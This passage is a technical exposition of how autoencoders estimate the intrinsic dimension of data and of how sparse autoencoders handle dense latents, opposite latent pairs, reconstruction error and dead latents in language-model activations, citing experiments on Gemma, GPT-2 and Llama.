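*Generative Models* (2026) notes that expressive enough autoencoders can compress data of any dimension into a single latent, but the resulting code is irregular. For example, an encoder could interleave the digits of two coordinates, so that (0.19, 0.50) becomes 0.1590. Raising the second coordinate by 0.01 changes this code by 0.0001, while raising the first by 0.01 changes it by 0.091. Trained networks are unlikely to learn this code, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that without regularisation, even ordinary autoencoders are not guaranteed to give nearby inputs nearby codes.

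In practice, autoencoders more often overestimate the dimension of the data than underestimate it. The reconstruction loss doesn't penalize the use of extra latents, so a wide code tends to use all of them. Sun, Thilak and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks*, trained a plain autoencoder with 128 latents on the MNIST digits, and its code had full rank, counting singular values above 1% of the largest.

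Principal component analysis of the code doesn't solve the problem, because the code may be curved. An autoencoder could represent a single coordinate t as (t, t²), which has rank two. In the linear case, the code was arbitrary only up to an invertible matrix. Here, any smooth reversible change of coordinates gives an equivalent code, as *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) points out for the space underlying a dataset.

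### The implicit rank-minimising autoencoder

Jing and colleagues tested whether training could produce a code of the right rank, using images whose dimension they knew. Each 32 × 32 pixel image showed one square or circle. The images varied along seven dimensions: three for the shape's colour, two for its position, one for its size and one for whether it was a square or a circle. The code had 32 latents.

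They inserted extra square matrices between the encoder and the decoder and trained everything together on the reconstruction loss alone. As explained earlier, gradient descent on stacked linear layers favours low rank. After training, the matrices are multiplied into one, which becomes part of the encoder. The encoder's nonlinear layers still have to flatten the data's curved surface so that it fits into a few linear dimensions.

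With two extra matrices, the covariance of the code on held-out images had a rank close to 7. Autoencoders with no regularisation, or with an L1 or L2 penalty on the code, used many more dimensions. The encoder can lower these penalties by shrinking all the latents, and the decoder can scale them back up.

Jing and colleagues describe the reconstructions as excellent for the unregularised autoencoder, both penalised versions and the version with two extra matrices. They omit the version with four extra matrices, which was apparently too many, and do not describe what went wrong.

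Further experiments tested whether the effect came from training the linear layers. Freezing the extra matrices at their random starting values made the code less concentrated and the images generated from it much worse. Making all the matrices share the same weights also weakened the effect. Nonlinear functions between the matrices removed it, so extra depth alone doesn't explain the low rank.

The rank also depends on settings unrelated to the data. The table shows results on MNIST with 128 latents. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones.

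| Extra matrices | Variance of starting weights | Rank of the code | Distance from real images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 70 | 44.0 |
| 4 | standard | 39 | 30.1 |
| 8 | standard | 8 | 37.4 |
| 8 | doubled | 43 | 33.8 |
| 8 | quadrupled | 66 | 49.0 |
| 12 | standard | 4 | 62.6 |

The same dataset therefore appears to have anywhere from 4 to 70 dimensions. We can't use image quality to identify the right value either, because the two results with the best image quality have ranks of 39 and 43.

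The rank-8 code kept most of the information about which digit an image shows. A classifier trained on the codes of 10 labelled images had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with 31.4% for the plain autoencoder's codes. With all 60,000 labels, both error rates were 1.9%.

Sun and colleagues traced part of the sensitivity to the starting weights. A product of random matrices has some large and some small singular values, and the gap grows with the number of matrices, so training is biased toward certain directions from the start, whatever the data. They instead started from orthogonal matrices, which scale all directions equally, and divided the learning rate of these layers by the number of such layers. On synthetic linear data of rank 8, the rank then settled at the correct value and barely changed with depth beyond 20 layers. With standard starting weights, learning had nearly stalled with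 24 or more layers.

### The principal component autoencoder

*PCAE* adds two terms to the reconstruction loss so that the latents come out in order of variance, as principal components do:

loss = reconstruction error + β(V + I)

V = Σ γᵢ Var(zᵢ), with 0 < γ₁ < γ₂ < … < 2

I = the average of | ‖z − z′‖² − d² | over pairs of inputs

Here z and z′ are the codes of two inputs, and d is the distance between the inputs along the data's surface. In practice, d is the length of the shortest path through a graph that links neighbouring data points.

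The term I makes distances in the code match distances along the surface. Without it, the encoder could stretch or shrink any latent, so the variances would be arbitrary. Once the distances match, the total variance of the code is fixed, and V only affects how that variance is divided among the latents. Suppose the code varies along two directions with variances 4 and 1, and the weights γ are 0.5 and 1. Putting the higher-variance direction first gives a penalty of 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3, while the reverse order gives 4.5.

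The weights must stay below 2 because shrinking the whole code also lowers V. For two independent inputs, the average squared difference in one latent is twice that latent's variance. Lowering the average squared distance between codes by 1 therefore lowers V by at most half the largest weight. With weights below 2, that decrease is less than 1, so it is always smaller than the resulting increase of 1 in I.

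The estimated dimension is the number of latents needed to account for 99% of the code's variance. *PCAE* compares this estimate with those from four other methods on two sets of computer-generated images, using 16 latents and objects of fixed shape. Among these methods, the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructs each input from the first latent, then the first two, and so on, and adds up the errors. PCA-AE trains its latents one at a time. ARD-VAE is a variational autoencoder (described below).

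| Method | dSprites (true value 4) | 3DShapes (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component autoencoder | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Implicit rank-minimising autoencoder | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| ARD-VAE | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| PCA-AE | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| V without I | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| I without V | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The principal component autoencoder gave the correct value in every run, and the last two rows show that it needs both terms.

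The method assumes that the data's surface can unroll into a flat space without stretching, which a closed loop cannot do. Suppose four equally spaced points A, B, C and D lie on a loop of length 4. Along the loop, A and C are 2 apart and B is 1 from each, so in a flat space B must be the midpoint between them. D must be at the same midpoint, but B and D are also 2 apart. The dSprites images contain such a loop because the shape rotates through a full turn. The exact result of 4 on that dataset may therefore depend partly on the 99% cut-off.

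The cut-off matters more for real images. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the estimate was 16 at 99% of the variance and 27 at 99.9%. *PCAE* notes that these figures agree with maximum-likelihood estimates of 17 and 26, obtained with 5 and 20 neighbours. The agreement only modestly supports the estimates, because both methods rely on distances between neighbouring points. The rank-minimising autoencoder gave 42 and 43.

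### How variational autoencoders switch latents off

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. The decoder receives a random value drawn from this distribution. The loss adds a penalty for each latent that measures how far its distribution is from a standard normal one:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, in which case the latent is pure noise and the decoder learns to ignore it. To carry information, μ has to vary between inputs and σ has to be small. If σ is 0.1 and μ has mean zero and variance 0.99, the average penalty is 2.3. Training keeps a latent active only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than its penalty. The number of active latents therefore depends on how the loss weights the two terms, as well as on the data.

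Jing and colleagues left the VAE out of their comparison of code spectra because it uses the whole code, so all its singular values tend to be large. But large singular values don't show that every latent carries information, because a latent that training has switched off still has a variance of 1 in the sampled codes that the decoder receives. The variance of the encoder's mean μ, or the effect of each latent on the decoder's output, is a better guide to which latents carry information.

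ARD-VAE replaces the fixed standard normal distribution with one whose parameters it learns for each latent, and scores latents by how strongly each one affects the decoder's output. In the table above, it overestimated both dimensions by one or two.

### A direction that principal components miss

In the previous examples, nonlinearity makes the code smaller. It can also reveal a direction that the covariance matrix doesn't show at all, as *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* demonstrates.

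Each data point in the model is random noise plus two signals. The first signal, λ, adds variance along a direction u, so principal component analysis can find u. The second, ν, lies along another direction v, but the model rescales the data along v so that their variance there equals that of the noise. In the main example, ν is √2 when the absolute value of λ is large and −√2 when it is small. The two signals are uncorrelated because positive and negative values of λ cancel out, but the absolute value of λ determines ν exactly.

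The autoencoder has one latent and uses the same weights w in the encoder and decoder, so its output is w σ(w·x), up to a scaling factor. If σ is linear, w lines up with u and overlaps with v no more than chance. If σ is a ReLU or one of several similar functions, and there is enough data, w overlaps with both u and v, so the latent mixes the two signals.

Whether the autoencoder finds v depends on the nonlinearity. Here ReLU finds it and tanh misses it. With tanh, the reconstruction error is the same for x and −x, so reversing the signs of a random half of the points doesn't change the training loss, even though it destroys the link between the size of λ and the sign of ν. For other kinds of dependence the result can be the opposite, with tanh finding v and ReLU missing it.

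In this model, test loss is a misleading measure of how well an autoencoder finds the hidden direction. As the previous section explained, nonlinear functions cannot reduce the reconstruction error when the decoder is linear. The linear autoencoder had the lowest test loss here, but when the researchers used w to predict which side of the hidden direction a point was on, it performed at chance, while the successful nonlinear autoencoders did clearly better. ReLU also had a higher test loss than the smoother ELU but made better predictions once there was enough data.

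This result depends partly on the decoder being linear. A deeper decoder could return points on a curve, and finding ν might then also reduce the reconstruction error. Still, the model shows that choosing an autoencoder by its test loss can select one that has missed a signal.

### Bottlenecks on hidden activations

In all these tests, the autoencoder reconstructs images or synthetic data. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used one to study the hidden activations of another network. The procedure has four steps:

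1. Train a classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer.
3. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure the classifier's accuracy.
4. Repeat with different code widths, and find the smallest width that preserves the original accuracy.

To check the method, Bonnasse-Gahot placed the centres of ten categories in a space of known dimension, rotated this space into 32 dimensions and scattered points around each centre, then trained a network with 32 hidden units to identify the categories. The network regained its full accuracy when the code width reached the true dimension, and wider codes did not improve it.

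Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe the case where the data came from a plane and the hidden layer had many more dimensions. The autoencoder revealed a two-dimensional space underlying the activations. The researchers conclude that the network had selected a space with the same dimension as the one that generated the data.

This is good evidence that a bottleneck can recover a dimension the classifier uses, but it doesn't show that all the activations lay on a two-dimensional surface. The scatter around the centres extended beyond the plane, and the test can't detect variation that leaves the predicted category unchanged. The experiment also has no linear baseline, so it is unclear whether principal components would have needed more than two dimensions.

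Bonnasse-Gahot found that 4 to 8 latents preserved the accuracy of a 128-unit layer in classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. More accurate networks needed fewer latents. However, telling ten classes apart is an easy test, because a nonlinear decoder can keep ten clusters separate even in two dimensions.

A nonlinear bottleneck should help most where activations are strongly curved. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compared linear and TwoNN estimates of the dimension of attention head outputs in vision transformers. The two estimates were similar in early layers, but the linear one kept growing with depth and the gap widened. The later layers are therefore a good place to test whether a nonlinear autoencoder improves on principal components, although the gap is only rough evidence of curvature.

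Some studies choose the bottleneck width in advance. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) compresses a language model's residual stream from 4,096 dimensions to two in order to plot how activations move through the layers. Because the width was fixed at two, the plot does not measure the stream's intrinsic dimension.

### When to trust the recovered dimension

The successful tests used data with a few known factors, each of which visibly changed the input. Data with detail at many scales is much harder. *Reduced Representations of Rayleigh-Bénard Flows via Autoencoders* (Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni, 2024) studied temperature maps of a simulated fluid heated from below. The Rayleigh number measures how strongly the heating drives the flow, which becomes turbulent as the number rises.

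A separate autoencoder was trained for each code width to find the narrowest code that reproduced even the smallest swirls. The rank-minimising method was then tried on the same data.

| Rayleigh number | Smallest sufficient width | Rank-minimising estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2 | 50 |
| 10⁷ | 75 | 450 |
| 10⁸ | 2,250 | none |

At the highest Rayleigh number, neither the reconstruction error nor the spectrum of the code had a sharp drop that would indicate a dimension. With two extra matrices, the code never captured the smallest swirls. With three, the code shrank to about 1,000 dimensions, but the error was ten times higher. An L1 penalty left about 2,000 active latents, which also missed the smallest swirls. Missing them barely raises the squared error, because most of the variance is in the large swirls.

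Published estimates for MNIST also disagree. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) lists estimates of 7 to 13, at most 10, and 9, along with accurate reconstructions from only 5 latents. The best rank can depend on the task. For autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that codes of rank 20 to 35 were best for classifying images, while the full rank of 128 was best for generating them.

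An estimate is therefore most credible when the code's spectrum drops sharply and the drop stays in the same place despite changes to the code width, starting weights and regularisation strength. The reconstruction must also preserve what matters about the data. Testing this for hidden activations requires running the rest of the network on the reconstructions and checking its full output, because accuracy on a few classes is too lenient a test.

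Language-model activations probably resemble the turbulent flow more than the coloured shapes, because their variance is spread over thousands of directions and the SciQ test suggests that low-variance details matter.

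## How sparse autoencoders represent dense, low-dimensional structure

Researchers choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has, so this number does not measure the rank of the activations. Even the number of latents that become active is a poor guide to rank, because an SAE limits how many latents are active at once, not how many dimensions they span. This limit makes it awkward for an SAE to represent a low-dimensional part of the activations that is present on nearly every token.

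### Sparsity and rank

We can compare two artificial datasets of vectors with 100 entries. The "rare directions" dataset has 1,000 random directions, each active 0.5% of the time, so a typical vector is the sum of about five of them. In the "ten dimensions" dataset, the vectors evenly fill a ten-dimensional subspace.

| | Rare directions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the data | about 91 | 10 |
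| Variance that ten linear latents can reconstruct | less than a fifth | all of it |
| Latents that an SAE can put to use | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dimensions that their decoder directions span | 100 | 10 |

The rare directions suit an SAE well, since a decoder that has learned them can rebuild each vector from about five latents.

An SAE can use just as many latents on the ten-dimensional data, but their decoder directions will all lie in the data's subspace, because any part of the output outside it is orthogonal to the data and only adds to the error. Dead latents are an exception because they never activate, so they can keep their initial directions.

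The extra latents are useful because few can be active together. Suppose the data spread evenly over a plane and only one latent can be active at a time. An SAE with four evenly spaced decoder directions then misses 18% of the variance, one with eight misses 5%, and one with 16 misses 1.3%, although the data have rank two.

The number of decoder directions needed rises steeply with dimension. Keeping the squared error below a quarter of each vector's squared length requires every vector to lie within 30 degrees of some decoder direction. Six directions are enough in a plane, but ten dimensions require more than 3,500. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that when the number of jointly active latents is fixed, a multi-dimensional feature can require exponentially many decoder directions as its dimension grows.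 They argue that this can cause feature splitting, in which several latents divide up a single network feature.

If ten latents could be active at once, 20 would be enough to represent the ten-dimensional data, with two pointing in opposite directions along each axis. The number of latents used therefore depends on the sparsity limit as well as the data.

### Dense latents and the removal experiment

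SAEs trained on language models usually contain some dense latents, active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers have disagreed about whether these are defects. In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the average interpretability of an SAE's latents can be misleading, because it doesn't penalise an SAE for latents that are often active but hard to interpret. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025) changes the training loss to discourage high-frequency latents. In the discussion of that post, one participant left open whether the solution is to interpret dense latents better or to train SAEs differently.

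Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They used the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the residual stream and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Delete this subspace from every activation.
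3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. As a control, delete the subspace of an equal number of latents that are not dense, and train another SAE.

The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either. Their number settled early and then stayed constant.

Dense latents did not reappear after the deletion. If the training procedure produced them from any data, they would have, so the experiment is good evidence that something in the activations causes them. The control deleted the same number of latents but probably less variance, because directions active on many tokens tend to carry more of it. A control that deleted equal variance would show whether density itself matters.

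The dense part is small. The percentages that Sun and colleagues report imply that a little over 100 of the 16,384 latents in the last layer are dense, so the dense latents can span at most that many of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions.

### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues took each pair of latents and multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. If both similarities are −0.95, the product is 0.90.

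Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked for such duplicates and found none. Pairs appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, in both Gemma layers the researchers checked, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), an earlier workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together. Each pair therefore represents position along one line. If the position is 3, one latent is 3 and the other is zero, and if the position is −3, the values swap. Two latents are needed because latents in these SAEs can't be negative.

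Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) propose *AbsTopK*, an SAE for features that run in both directions. It keeps the latent activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, so one latent can represent both directions.

Opposite directions also appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where two different, rarely active features shared one dimension. A pair of opposite latents in an SAE could therefore represent either two features or one variable with a positive and a negative side. A single variable is more likely if one or the other latent is active on most tokens.

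### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B into six types. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. The model has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25.

| Type | What the latents follow | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout |
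| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this particular text | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Nullspace | Directions that the final readout almost ignores | Near the output |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Many layers |

It makes sense for some of these signals to be dense. Every token has a position, for example, and predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the token is.

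The context-binding latents don't have a fixed meaning. In one text, a layer-12 pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such pairs affect the model, the researchers pushed the activations towards one side or the other while the model wrote. A second language model then judged which side's passages the new text resembled.

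For the most successful pairs, over three-quarters of the changes in judgement were in the intended direction. When the judge compared the new text with passages from other documents, it usually couldn't match the text to either side. For the pairs with the most changes, it was undecided in 53% to 80% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% for passages from the same document. The pairs may therefore mark which topic is current, although a very abstract general meaning is hard to rule out.

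The nullspace latents affect the entropy of the model's prediction, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A latent counted as this type if more than a fifth of the length of its encoder direction lay in the ten directions to which the final readout matrix responds least. Few latents overall pass this test, but in the last layer about 40% of the dense latents do.

These directions have an indirect effect because the model rescales each activation to a standard length just before the readout. Suppose the part that the readout uses has length 3 and the ignored part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the used part at 0.6. Without the ignored part, it would have length 1, so the scores would be two-thirds larger and the probabilities would concentrate on fewer tokens.

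When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of nullspace latents, entropy fell, but it fell much less when they held the rescaling factor fixed. A direction can therefore carry a lot of variance and affect the output without distinguishing one possible next token from another. Other nullspace latents had little effect on entropy, so rescaling explains only some of them.

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), another workshop paper, describes dense latents as aligned with the main directions of variance. Sun and colleagues report fuller results that only partly support this. They found one pair of dense latents that closely matched the first principal component (cosine similarity above 0.75) and persisted across changes to the SAE's width or sparsity. The other dense latents mostly lay outside the top five components.

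The six types cover less than half of the dense latents. The researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

### Why a dense variable gets two latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives opposite pairs from the training objective. The theory looks for the code that minimises

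average of ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ Σzᵢ

where no latent zᵢ can be negative, every decoder direction has length 1, and the reconstruction includes a learned offset b.

Suppose the data lie on a line and λ is very small. The reconstruction is then almost perfect, so the best solution is the one with the smallest latents. For each point, the latents add up to its distance from the offset, so the best offset is the median, which minimises the total distance. The table gives two examples with five tokens each.

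| Values | Best offset | Best code | Sum of the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 | 0 | One latent, active on 2 tokens | 7 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2 | Two opposite latents, each active on 2 tokens | 12 |

In the second row, a single latent with an offset of 0 would give a sum of 16. In general, one latent is best if more than half the inputs share the lowest value, and two opposite latents are best if fewer do. Neither side of a median can contain more than half the points, which would explain why dense latents are rarely active on more than 50% of tokens.

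For data on a line, a third latent never helps, even if the data includes a cluster of very large values, because adding a second latent in the same direction would leave the total activity unchanged. When Dorrell optimised a code with ten latents for such data, only two became active, and both matched the predicted formula.

With more dimensions, extra latents do help. If a point activates two perpendicular latents with values 3 and 4, the values sum to 7, while a single latent pointing straight at it would need a value of only 5. Because a smaller sum is better, the ideal code has one latent for each ray from the offset that contains data. On a cross-shaped dataset in a plane, 4 out of 30 latents became active, one for each arm. When data fill ten dimensions evenly, nearly every point lies on its own ray, so an SAE can keep dividing the space indefinitely as it gets wider.

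The theory penalises the sum of the latents, whereas the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied limit or penalise the number of active ones. A similar argument probably applies to these SAEs. If most values of a variable lie near the middle of its range, an offset there makes them small enough to drop, which frees active latents for other uses.

### Are dense latents features of the network?

The removal experiment is evidence that the network itself produces the subspace that varies on most tokens. Dorrell's theory supports the view that the SAE divides each line into a positive and a negative latent. The point where one latent switches off and the other switches on also comes from the SAE, since it depends on the offset. A researcher who interpreted the two latents separately could mistake a single variable for two concepts.

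Even the choice of directions within the subspace may be arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random initializations found the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Linear autoencoders can mix their latents in the same way. Sparsity normally prevents such mixing because some choices of directions give sparser codes than others, but when nearly everything in a subspace is active at once, no choice gives a much sparser code than another.

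*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that, across several models and SAE designs, the latents that changed from one training run to the next were concentrated in lower-rank subspaces that stayed the same. In synthetic data with low-rank features, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. However, the unstable latents in real models were mostly rare ones that responded to surface details of the text and had little effect on the reconstruction, so they were not simply the dense latents.

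The title claim of Sun and colleagues' paper is therefore well supported for the dense subspace as a whole, but applying it to a single latent needs further evidence, such as the drop in entropy after removing a nullspace pair.

### A separate branch for the dense part

If the dense part has few dimensions, a small linear autoencoder can represent it more cheaply than an SAE. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, add one in parallel with the SAE. In symbols, the combined reconstruction is

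x̂ = UVx + Dz + b

Here V reduces the activation x to r numbers and U maps them back, while Dz + b is the usual SAE reconstruction. The r numbers can be positive or negative and can all be active on every token without counting towards the sparsity limit.

Tests of the method used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with r = 24 and two kinds of SAE. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents varies by token. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the model's activation on its own.

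The branch reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, both SAEs also did better at sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept. They also improved on a test of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected.

Deng and colleagues then removed different parts of the activations and measured the effect on the model.

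| Removed | Rise in next-token cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| The 24 dimensions of the branch | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 SAE latents most aligned with the branch | 2.9 times |

Removing the branch's dimensions also reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-aligned latents hardly changed it. These results fit the context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found at the same depth in the same model. A text's topic usually stays the same for many tokens, so it is unsurprising that the code for it is dense.

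The cross-entropy figures are harder to interpret. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a cross-entropy of about 12.5. If the intact model's cross-entropy were 2, multiplying it by 7.5 would give 15, which is worse than guessing. Losing information can't fully explain such a result. The later layers probably received activations unlike any that occur in normal use, which may have caused some of the damage.

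The comparison with principal components is also surprising, because Deng and colleagues describe the two 24-dimensional subspaces as geometrically almost identical. The small part where they differ must have a large effect. In the SciQ test, by contrast, removing the top fifty components of the final layer barely changed accuracy. The two tests also differ in that many later layers depend on the activations at layer 12, and predicting every token is more demanding than choosing among four answers.

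These results support treating the dense part separately, but they don't show that exactly 24 dimensions are inherently dense. The researchers set the rank in advance, and a linear branch trained on squared error will capture high-variance directions whether or not a sparse code would represent them well. The branch also doesn't explain what it captures, because its 24 numbers are as arbitrary as the latents of any linear autoencoder.

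### What the reconstruction leaves out

The idea for a dense branch came partly from earlier work on SAE errors. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error approached a constant above zero as SAEs grew, and suggested that activations contain some denser structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error vector, x − x̂, in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

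A linear map from the activation to the error, fitted on some tokens and tested on new ones, explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. If an SAE ignored one direction completely, its error along that direction would be the activation's component there, which a linear map can predict exactly. SAEs of this kind also produce reconstructions that are about 10% too short, but the predicted errors did not point along the activations closely enough for this shrinkage to be the main cause of the predictability.

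Engels and colleagues inferred that SAEs were mostly failing to learn some large linear subspaces, and suggested adding a low-rank dense branch. But even if a linear map predicts the SAE's error well, the missing part may not have low rank, because the map can use every dimension. Many rare features the SAE hasn't learned could also make the error partly predictable.

The rest of the error, which the linear map could not predict, behaved differently. In middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active latents was the same, while the linear part shrank. Three further tests suggested that it contained fewer features still waiting to be learned:

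- An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error.
- Its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.
- A slower encoder that searched for the best latents for each token reduced the total error by 3% to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. Curved features are one possible source of it.

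Dorrell derives a limit on what an optimal SAE can leave in its error. Suppose a missing variable takes the values s and −s equally often, including when a given latent is off. The absolute cosine similarity between the variable's direction and that latent's decoder direction can then be at most λ/s. With λ = 0.3, the limit is 0.3 for s = 1 and 0.03 for s = 10. Above the limit, the SAE could lower its loss by changing when the latent is active. Strong variables can therefore stay in the error only if they are nearly perpendicular to every decoder direction, while weak ones can stay at almost any angle.

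An SAE trained on GPT-2's activations for web text met this condition on English, French and German text. On computer code, its errors slightly exceeded the limit, and those of a much smaller SAE exceeded it by up to 1.9 times. Most of the latents involved were active on spaces, including indentation. An SAE can therefore miss useful structure in one kind of text even if its errors look acceptable on another.

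Squared error also affects which directions an SAE learns. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compares it with an objective that preserves linear readouts, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. For each target, the method fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, with a penalty on large weights. The loss measures how much their predictions differ, averaged equally over all possible targets.

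The theorem replaces the sparsity limit with a simpler limit on rank. Leaving out a direction with singular value σ in the activation matrix adds σ² to the squared error and (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² to the readout error, where n is the number of rows and λ is the strength of the readout penalty.

| σ²/(nλ) | Squared-error cost, in units of nλ | Readout cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
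| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

Leaving out the strongest direction in the table adds ten times as much squared error as leaving out the next one. The two omissions add similar amounts of readout error, because a readout can recover both directions well. But both kinds of error rise with σ, so when limited to r directions, both objectives keep the top r principal components and drop the weaker ones, even though one of them is meant to preserve readouts in general.

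Giving some targets more weight, which requires deciding beforehand which targets matter, can change the order. If the targets along the direction with a ratio of 1 count four times as much, the loss from leaving that direction out is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is more than the 0.83 for the direction with a ratio of 10.

In a real SAE, how often a feature is active also matters. Missing a feature with a value of 10 on one token in a thousand adds an average of 0.1 to the squared error, while missing a direction with a value of only 1 on half of all tokens adds 0.5. Minimizing squared error therefore favors using latents for a dense subspace early in training, as Sun and colleagues observed.

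SAE reconstructions can also differ in ways that the rank theorem doesn't cover. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes but preserve different readouts. For example, one could halve the first of two equally strong variables while the other halves the second. On GPT-2, adding the readout objective reduced readout error by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with almost no change in squared error. But when GPT-2 ran on the reconstructions, it did worse on a task that requires working out which person a sentence refers to. In a Pythia model, the new objective didn't make concepts easier to predict from a few latents.

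## How activation geometry leaves sparse autoencoder latents dead

Many SAEs contain dead latents, which never become active on a large sample of data. They are most common where activations have a low effective rank. A large average activation also produces dead latents, even when the activations vary in every direction, so dead latents alone do not establish low-rank structure.

### How a latent dies

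For each input, the encoder computes one number per latent, called the pre-activation. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and a ReLU also sets any negative ones to zero. When a latent is zero, its decoder direction adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. If the latent is zero on every input, training never updates those weights. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the offset b or the pre-activations of other latents.

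A latent can therefore be dead because its pre-activation is never positive, or because it is sometimes positive but never among the k largest.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an extra loss, AuxK, which trains the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

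Published percentages of dead latents are not always comparable. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, while other researchers use samples of 100,000.

### Dead latents and effective rank

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues counted the dead latents in these SAEs and compared the counts with the effective rank of the activations. The SAEs trained on attention outputs in all layers and on MLP outputs in the last two layers had the most dead latents, and these activations also had the lowest effective ranks.

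Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs with several widths and values of k. The table shows the share of dead latents in the SAEs with 32,768 latents, ordered by effective rank, which is computed from singular values.

| Activations | Effective rank | Dead with k = 32 | Dead with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
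| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |

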